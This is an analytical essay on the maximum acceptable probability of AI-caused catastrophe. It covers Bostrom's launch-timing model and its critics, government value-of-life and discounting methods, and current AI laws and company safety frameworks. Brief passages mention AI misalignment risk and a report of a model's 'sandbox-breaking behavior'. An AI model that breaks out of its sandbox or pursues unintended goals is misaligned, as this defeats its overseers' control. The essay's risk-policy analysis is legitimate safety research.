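In Bostrom's calculation, if the starting risk is 50% and safety doesn't improve, a planner who doesn't discount the future should launch at once, while one who discounts it at 3% a year should never launch. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good, the second planner should also launch at once.

The first reversal happens because most of the gain lies centuries away. At a 3% annual discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk therefore drops from 97% to 44%, just below the 50% risk being considered. Doubling the quality of later life raises the discounted value of the longer life from 33 to 65 years and the break-even risk to 72%.

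Discounting also affects the best time to launch. These are Bostrom's delays for a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year:

| Discount rate | Wait if later life is no better | Wait if later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If AI only makes life longer, a successful launch changes little for most people until they would otherwise have died, so an impatient person has no reason to hurry and a strong reason to avoid dying now. But if AI also improves life straight away, every year of waiting postpones the improvement, and an impatient person minds that delay more.

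Bostrom says that discounting speeds up the launch if life after it is sufficiently better than life before, but in his formula this also depends on how fast safety improves. When life after launch is twice as good, discounting shortens the wait only if safety improves by more than about 2.4% a year. When progress is slower, a higher discount rate lengthens any wait. A higher rate always lowers the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching.

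### When extra years are worth less

So far the model treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore makes each extra year worth less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics research.

On this curve, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the simple break-even risk falls from 97% to 93%. The effect on timing is also modest. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the discount rate is 3%, and later life is twice as good, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch falls from 25% to 21%.

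That curvature still describes someone very willing to gamble. Without discounting, a person with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying instantly and living anything over about 102 more years. Describing someone who would refuse that bet requires a stronger curvature, which lowers the limit on acceptable risk from AI.

### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, that system exists today, and safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. For a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years, until the rapid progress ends. The pause cuts the risk roughly in half, so a starting risk of 20% falls to about 10% by launch.

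If the system is five years away and safety research improves by only 5% a year until then, the model's best plan for the same two starting risks is to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The policy depends on his guess that studying the real system is far more productive than preparing for it, and he advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

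He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. The information from testing can justify accepting either less risk or more. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In a similar scenario with faster progress after the first 1.3 years, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%.

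The case for a short pause weakens if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine lowered the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 at a discount rate of 1.5%. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although Bostrom admits it would greatly change his results. Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

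Bostrom is wary of pauses in practice because governments might exempt military projects, developers might move to less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks a ban is worse in theory than a law that allows deployment only once a system meets a safety standard, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough. The difficulty of specifying criteria is a problem for any risk threshold, including one derived from his model.

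### Old and young, sick and healthy

No single launch date is best for everyone, because people have different numbers of years left to live. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. The risks they should accept differ almost fourfold, even though they may agree about the danger and neither gives any weight to future generations.

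People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore thinks that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries.

Bostrom considers the objection that the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger one has a stronger claim just for having lived less. He also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and that more adds little. This would justify a much longer wait, since the old would have little to gain and the young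 could lose decades. He suspects that this view reflects the illness and loneliness of old age today, which AI might remove. Even now, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Family ties might soften the conflict. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and Bostrom guesses that these effects roughly cancel. He also warns that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may prefer to wait, and the launch might never happen.

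A reader on the forum questioned the model's assumption that everybody receives the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The break-even risk would then be about 1 in 78,000 instead of 97%. Bostrom recognises that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others, but leaves this outside the paper's scope.

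### Caring less about the unborn

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, called its moral standpoint "sociopathic". He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality. Under the simple model, a 3% chance of a 1,400-year life would have been enough to justify that gamble.

Bostrom had already told another critic that he doesn't endorse the standpoint as a complete view. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which competing moral theories share influence over a decision. In reply to Habryka, he argued that governments come closer to serving only their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive today, and they leave large debts to later generations.

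Habryka accepted that governments give future people less weight, but said this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. He suggested asking any politician about a world where everybody became infertile but otherwise lived happily, and was confident they would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that his earlier papers had taken the opposite view, which is even further from how governments behave, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a position they don't fully hold. These are reasons for writing the paper, but they don't address Habryka's distinction.

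The evidence about what people think is mixed. Habryka cited nuclear waste rules, but such rules, like those for Yucca Mountain, don't require that anyone exist in the future. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

### What people want besides more years

A person-affecting view can count interests other than years of good life. Jan Kulveit objected on the forum that people alive today also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and a world they can understand. If those wishes count, extinction harms people alive today in ways beyond the years they lose. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which he had set aside. That excludes a preference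 of living people from a calculation that is supposed to be about them.

Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* He guesses that ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is not a survey result, but it fits the reluctance about coin flips that Bostrom describes. Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched. When Kulveit raised a related point, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it.

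Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people killed. The model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Jones's planner is also indifferent between the two. Most people would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to find the first worse, because the second is certain to leave survivors who could have children.

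Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. Choosing victims by lottery would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to reject the second deal, but they don't make the first one better.

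### A conditional result quoted as advice

Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper as a vague argument for speeding up AI and fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this "plausible" and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. In May 2026, Futurism's *Matrix Math* reported that Bostrom considered superintelligence "worth the risk" of extinction, without mentioning that the calculation leaves out future generations.

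The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards its limits as a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. He says the thought of policymakers using it gives him nightmares, and he worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei of Anthropic to press ahead. Some of the paper's wording supports his complaint. Its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

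### If future people count

Bostrom hasn't extended the analysis to include future generations. In August 2026 the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was still version 1.0, and its opening note says that such an analysis "might never get done".

The reader who found the wrong delay tried a small step in that direction by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best selfish plan is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. With the same 10% sacrifice, every immediate launch in Bostrom's basic timing table became a delay of at least four years.

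His formula can also give a rough answer for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival. For this person, the harm from waiting is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, rather than the 2.5% of people who die each year. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI come to about 0.07% a year. If successful AI would remove those dangers, and safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the limit is about 0.7% instead of 19%. If the risk from AI starts at 50%, the wait is about 41 years instead of nine.

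The gap between the two limits depends on whether waiting helps. If safety never improved and the other dangers never passed, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would accept almost any risk.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already compared the risk of launching AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk, and warned that giving them better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

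## Government cost-benefit analysis: counting present citizens

Governments already decide which safety measures to fund by asking what living people would pay for them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this method would justify much more spending to prevent AI disasters, nuclear wars and pandemics, even if future generations don't matter at all. Posner had applied similar reasoning to particle colliders. If Shulman and Thornley are right, a government could act on extinction risk without settling how much the future is worth.

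### How agencies price a small risk

Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life in two ways. They can ask a representative sample of people what they would pay to cut their chance of dying this year by, say, 1 in 10,000. Or they can look at what people do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. If workers earn $1,000 a year more in a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, the implied value is

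$1,000 / (1/10,000) = $10 million

European agencies tend to rely on surveys to estimate the value of a statistical life, and American agencies on wages. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists a value for each year, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The increase reflects inflation and rising real incomes.

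### The $646 billion calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total of 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

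They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happens, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. For 330 million people, the benefit is

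0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit at 7% a year, as if the government paid the full cost at the start and the risk fell only after ten years. The $7 million is the lowest value in the Transportation Department's range for 2021. At the current central value of $14.2 million, the benefit would be about $1.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that Americans already alive in 2025 would receive 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion.

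The estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so a cut of 0.05 points would not be worth $400 billion. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

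AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On its own, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### Would voters pay for more?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for this policy, partly because voters would reject one that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, cutting extinction risk by one in a billion saves 10 million lives on average. At $7 million per life, that would justify spending $70 trillion, more than two years of American output. A government that reasoned this way might pay scientists to abandon technologies that carry only a tiny risk, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this.

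This is convincing for someone who expects a very long future, but not for everyone who gives future people full weight. If Thorstad's pessimistic case is right and the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, extinction would mean the loss of 50 billion lives. The same one-in-a-billion cut in risk then saves 50 lives and is worth $350 million. The extreme demands come from combining full weight for future people with a forecast that humanity will be safe for a very long time.

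Public opinion is also less settled than the argument suggests. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But these answers don't show how much people would pay to prevent extinction, and Shulman and Thornley want governments to count concern for the future only as far as citizens will pay for it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. The Justice Department set a precedent for counting such concern when it included what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who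 do.

The ordinary method could also be unpopular. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that spending on AI safety should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That annual amount, for AI alone, is over three-quarters of Shulman and Thornley's budget for ten years.

Shulman and Thornley's case that the method is feasible rests partly on agencies already using it, but one agency has recently cut back its use. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency considered its past estimates too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Newsday that using a value of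 zero for lives saved was "unprecedented". The harm from fine particles is far better documented than the risk from AI, so an agency that finds those estimates too uncertain would probably also reject Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points.

### Does it reduce the risk by almost as much?

Shulman and Thornley also claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. Many of the best ways to protect the long-term future, such as AI safety research, also save living people at low cost, so ordinary analysis would already justify them, and each further measure would reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. If safer research halves one of these chances and better monitoring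 halves the other, the first measure adopted reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.25.

Jones built a model in 2025 that can test the claim. In the model, a representative American faces a 1% risk of extinction from AI at the end of ten years and decides how much income to spend on reducing that risk. Spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

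| Policy | Share of GDP spent each year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0% | 1% |
| Best for people alive now | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Best if one future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| Unlimited spending | No limit | 0.5% |

The selfish policy achieves two-thirds of the greatest possible reduction, so "almost as much" is somewhat overstated. If spending is less effective, and a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best selfish policy spends 7.2% of GDP and leaves a risk of 0.93%, achieving only about 15% of the possible reduction.

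Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. With no weight on future people, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. The average rose to 18.4% when he added a future generation as large as the present population, with each new life worth twice the average remaining life today. When he instead raised the highest possible extinction risk from 2% to 10%, the average was 20.7%, so disagreement about the risk can change the budget as much as giving this modest weight to future people.

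In a third of the runs that counted only present citizens, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When the future generation also counted, this share fell to 15%. So in 18% of runs, a modest concern for later people would justify spending on protection that the ordinary method would not.

To a longtermist who counts 10^16 lives, even the small difference between a 0.67% and a 0.5% risk is worth 17 trillion lives. Shulman and Thornley's claim is more persuasive as a reason to cooperate on the first large increase in spending, when both sides want much the same things.

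### From a budget to a maximum risk

Both calculations show how much to spend on safety, but neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. If AI carried a 2% extinction risk that no spending could reduce, the optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero, and the 2% risk would remain. Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and asks only how much to invest in making it safer.

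Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development. The main loss from slowing or stopping AI would be the benefits people miss. Setting a threshold therefore requires estimating those benefits, as in Jones's earlier growth models.

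With such an estimate, the value of a statistical life converts directly into a limit. If AI brings each person a benefit worth B dollars, and the value of a statistical life is V, the highest risk of death worth accepting is

p* = B/V

If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a benefit of $1,000 per person would justify a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a benefit of $10 would justify a risk of one in a million. In the running example, the project worth 80 million lives would bring each of 8 billion people a benefit of $100,000, which gives the same limit of about 1% as before.

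The number of people cancels out, as in Jones's first growth model, unless some people bear the risk without sharing the benefit. If only 330 million Americans received the $1,000 but AI endangered all 8 billion people, and every life had the same value, the limit would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 240,000. Counting people alive today in other countries can therefore change the limit by a factor of about 24, even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only American lives, although a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk would save at least 5 million people worldwide on average.

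### Many small risks and one shared risk

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about very small risks, and applying it to large ones is doubtful. A worker who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not agree to certain death for $10 million. As the risk grows, the compensation people demand rises faster than the risk does, so B/V allows too much risk. At a 1% risk, the formula already implies $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. People can pay that much only over many years. Their wealth limits what they can spend to remove a risk, but not the compensation they can demand for accepting one, which is the relevant amount for a threshold.

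Like Jones's planner, the method treats a shared risk the same as many separate ones. The limit from B/V is the same whether 8 billion people each face an independent 1 in 10,000 risk, which would kill about 800,000, or share a single 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies.

Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Wage data can't settle this question. A roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work expects family, friends and country to survive even if the roofer dies in a fall, and can usually look for another job. So the roofer's wage doesn't show how much extra people would pay to avoid a disaster that also killed everyone they cared about. If they would pay ten times as much, the 1 in 10,000 limit would fall to 1 in 100,000. Some of that extra amount might reflect a wish for humanity to continue, in which case the value of the future would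 enter the calculation through the preferences of living people.

Because the probability of extinction is so uncertain, Lashkari also considers ambiguity aversion, which in his formula means planning for the worst probability in a plausible range. If estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.1% to 5%, a regulator would compare the 5% with the limit. A project with a limit of 1% would then fail, although it would pass at 0.1%.

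### The official discount rate

A government that counts only present citizens still faces a contested choice about time. Since 1993, a presidential order has required American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how in Circular A-4.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 told agencies to use discount rates of 3%, an estimate of how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and 7%, an estimate of the pre-tax return on private investment. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that in 2023 OMB proposed a single rate of 1.7% and then settled on 2%. OMB also set lower rates for distant effects, falling from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to its announcement, reproduced by the American Economic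 Association.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, accepted the method behind the new 2% rate as defensible but doubted that an average of past bond yields would match future conditions. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which monitors federal environmental policy, favours the rate and writes in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts in economics and philosophy widely support it.

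At the end of January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 text, and OMB did so in February. The rates for regulations are therefore 3% and 7% again. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of the companion circular on federal spending programmes, which uses 7%. The rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for leases and similar decisions and don't replace either rule.

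The table shows the value of Shulman and Thornley's 181,500 lives at each rate if the benefit arrives after 10 years, as they assume, or after 50.

| Discount rate | Benefit after 10 years | Benefit after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $646 billion | $43 billion |
| 3% | $945 billion | $290 billion |
| 2% | $1.04 trillion | $472 billion |

After 10 years, the $400 billion package passes at every rate. After 50 years, it passes only at the 2% rate that the government has withdrawn. The value of a statistical life is held at $7 million throughout. If that value rose with incomes, and incomes grew by 2% a year, the growth would cancel a 2% discount rate.

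The discount rate also changes the maximum acceptable risk, and whether it raises or lowers it depends on when the benefit and the catastrophe occur. If AI gives each person $1,000 now, the possible catastrophe is 50 years away, and each life is valued at $10 million, the maximum is about 0.03% at a 2% rate and 0.3% at a 7% rate, because the higher rate reduces the present value of the loss. If the danger is immediate and the benefit is $1,000 a year for 40 years, the higher rate reduces the present value of the benefit, and the maximum falls from 0.27% to 0.13%.

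Until 2026 the British government used a discount rate of 3.5%. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks this down into 2% for rising incomes, 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophic risk. The Treasury cited research that put plausible values for pure time preference between 0 and 1%. It has since lowered the headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

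The allowance for catastrophic risk covers unpredictable shocks such as natural disasters. HM Treasury explains that a high value implies consuming more now because bad shocks may be coming. That makes sense for a bridge that a disaster might destroy, but not for a policy meant to prevent the disaster, because a higher risk would make the policy appear less valuable. An analyst using a discount rate that includes this allowance to set a limit for AI would have to remove whatever part of the allowance represents the catastrophe the limit is supposed to prevent.

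## AI laws and company frameworks as they stand

None of the main AI rules adopted by late 2026 appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The European Union asks developers of the most advanced models to decide how much risk is acceptable and to justify their decision. California requires them to publish their safety policies, and the White House relies on voluntary promises. Each company therefore still has to decide how much risk to take.

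### Rules without a maximum

The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for computing power rather than for risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of these models can comply by following a code of practice drafted by independent experts. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies.

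Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must estimate the probability and severity of each risk and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. To judge this, it must define risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

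The code's rules for this decision set no maximum risk and don't mention future generations. A company may express its risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". One of the code's examples measures damage in euros, and a company that used this measure for extinction would need to put a price on the human species, like Posner's $600 trillion. The code doesn't rule out either of the break-even risks in the running example, 1% and 8 in a billion.

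California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act also defines the harm it covers by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. Neither law sets a maximum probability for that harm.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law may even discourage companies from stating numerical limits, because a promise to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 is easier to break than a promise to keep it "low".

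On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). These audits won't settle whether the risk is acceptable, since a system can work as intended and still help someone build a weapon. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

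The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Those standards could still include a limit on risk, but none of the commitments reported so far sets one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, writes that the administration reportedly finished a separate voluntary framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it includes a numerical limit on risk.

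The American proposal closest to a risk threshold is *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte. Under its definition, a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk when "the anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. This definition sets the limit at the break-even risk but doesn't specify whose lives count. A project with a 0.5% chance of extinction and a benefit worth 80 million lives would pass if only living people count, but would fail by a factor of more than 500,000 if the loss also included 10^16 future lives. A court deciding such a case would have to choose between these two ways of counting.

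### What companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Twelve companies then published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

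The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Meta scored highest on stating a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, with 22%. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI 13% and the others less than 10%. No company defined its tolerance by combining a severity with a probability, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance.

OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company gave a probability at which it would stop. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Many accounts of how AI could cause extinction begin with misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind set no criteria for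 acceptable misalignment risk because it considered its thresholds in that area exploratory.

These scores cover only what the frameworks promised in writing as of 2025. A company could be more or less careful than its framework requires. Reasonable evaluators could also disagree about individual scores, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, one of those scored.

Companies also publish risk assessments of particular models. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. People might use "low" for a risk of 1% or one in a million. In the running example, even one in a million would be too high for someone who adds 10^16 future lives to the loss, so that person can't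 tell from a verbal rating whether to accept the risk.

Some companies mention benefits, though also without numbers, so readers can't tell how many lives a given benefit would have to be worth. In 2018 Google pledged to go ahead with potentially harmful applications only where it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's 2025 framework pairs its risk assessments with assessments of benefits, and that Anthropic weighed the two when it defined its deployment standards.

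### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to keep relying on capability thresholds but to derive them from a stated risk threshold, which a company or regulator would set first. Experts would then build a risk model that traces the steps from an AI system's capabilities to harm. They would use the model to work out which capabilities push the risk over the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down.

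Suppose ten groups a year try to make a pathogen that could kill everyone, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a year. If the regulator lets AI add at most another 1 in 100,000, a model may at most double each group's chance. The company would look for an ability that has roughly this effect, such as helping a beginner work out why a laboratory step failed, and make that ability its capability threshold. If safeguards kept nine of the ten groups from getting any help, the model could raise the remaining group's chance elevenfold before reaching the limit.

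Views about the value of the future influence the risk threshold the regulator sets, which affects every later step. If concern for later generations led the regulator to lower the limit to one in a million a year, a model without safeguards would be allowed to raise each group's chance by only 10%. A laboratory test probably couldn't detect such a small difference. The company would have to install safeguards much earlier, or show in some other way that the model's help was negligible.

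In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a large disaster, without estimating how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, because a dangerous ability does little harm if attackers can't access the model or if society has good defences. Two abilities that trigger the same safeguards may also carry very different risks.

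Most regulators in other industries copied their risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues name shipping as a notable exception, where regulators weighed costs and benefits systematically. Even the shipping regulators took their ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, and they estimated the benefits from company revenues. Revenue would miss much of the value of AI's scientific discoveries, including most of their potential benefit to people not yet born.

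Koessler and colleagues also favour setting the threshold in advance because a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. But a fixed limit tempts the company to lower its risk estimate until the model falls within it. They suggest splitting the work, so that one assessor estimates how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, for example, and another estimates how much it helps with releasing it. Regulators may still need to make their own estimates.

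### Deaths, dollars and deadlines

A law that covers any incident with more than 50 casualties puts human extinction in the same category as a large industrial accident. Even leaving future generations aside, extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as an accident with 50 deaths. Such a definition only determines which risks a company must manage. The company may treat the worst of them much more strictly, but the definition doesn't require it to.

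Pairing deaths with dollars also implies a rough price for a life. xAI's figures of 100 deaths or $1 billion come to $10 million per death, close to the value of a statistical life that American agencies use. OpenAI's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars suggests a price nearer $100 million. These estimates are crude because OpenAI's definition also covers grave injuries, and the companies may not have intended them. The price applies only to people who die, so people who would never be born add nothing to the total.

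The period over which harm counts is another such choice. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit companies' yearly business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm would fall outside the window. So would extinction that followed 30 years of gradual loss of human control. A short window can exclude the period when most of the harm would occur, as could the 10,000-year limit for Yucca Mountain that the court struck down.

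A company also has to decide whether less of one risk can make up for more of another. The EU's code requires companies to judge a model's overall risk as well as each separate risk, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly leave out how to combine the separate risks. Ziosi and colleagues also describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if other risks fall by at least as much.

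Suppose an AI system lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 800 million people by one percentage point. This saves 8 million lives on average. If only people alive today count, an added extinction risk of 0.1% would cancel the gain. If extinction also prevents 10^16 future lives, and humanity would recover fully from the pandemic, an added risk of only about 8 in 10 billion would cancel it. Applying the principle here requires deciding what the future is worth, even though the principle appears neutral.

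### Risk compared with what?

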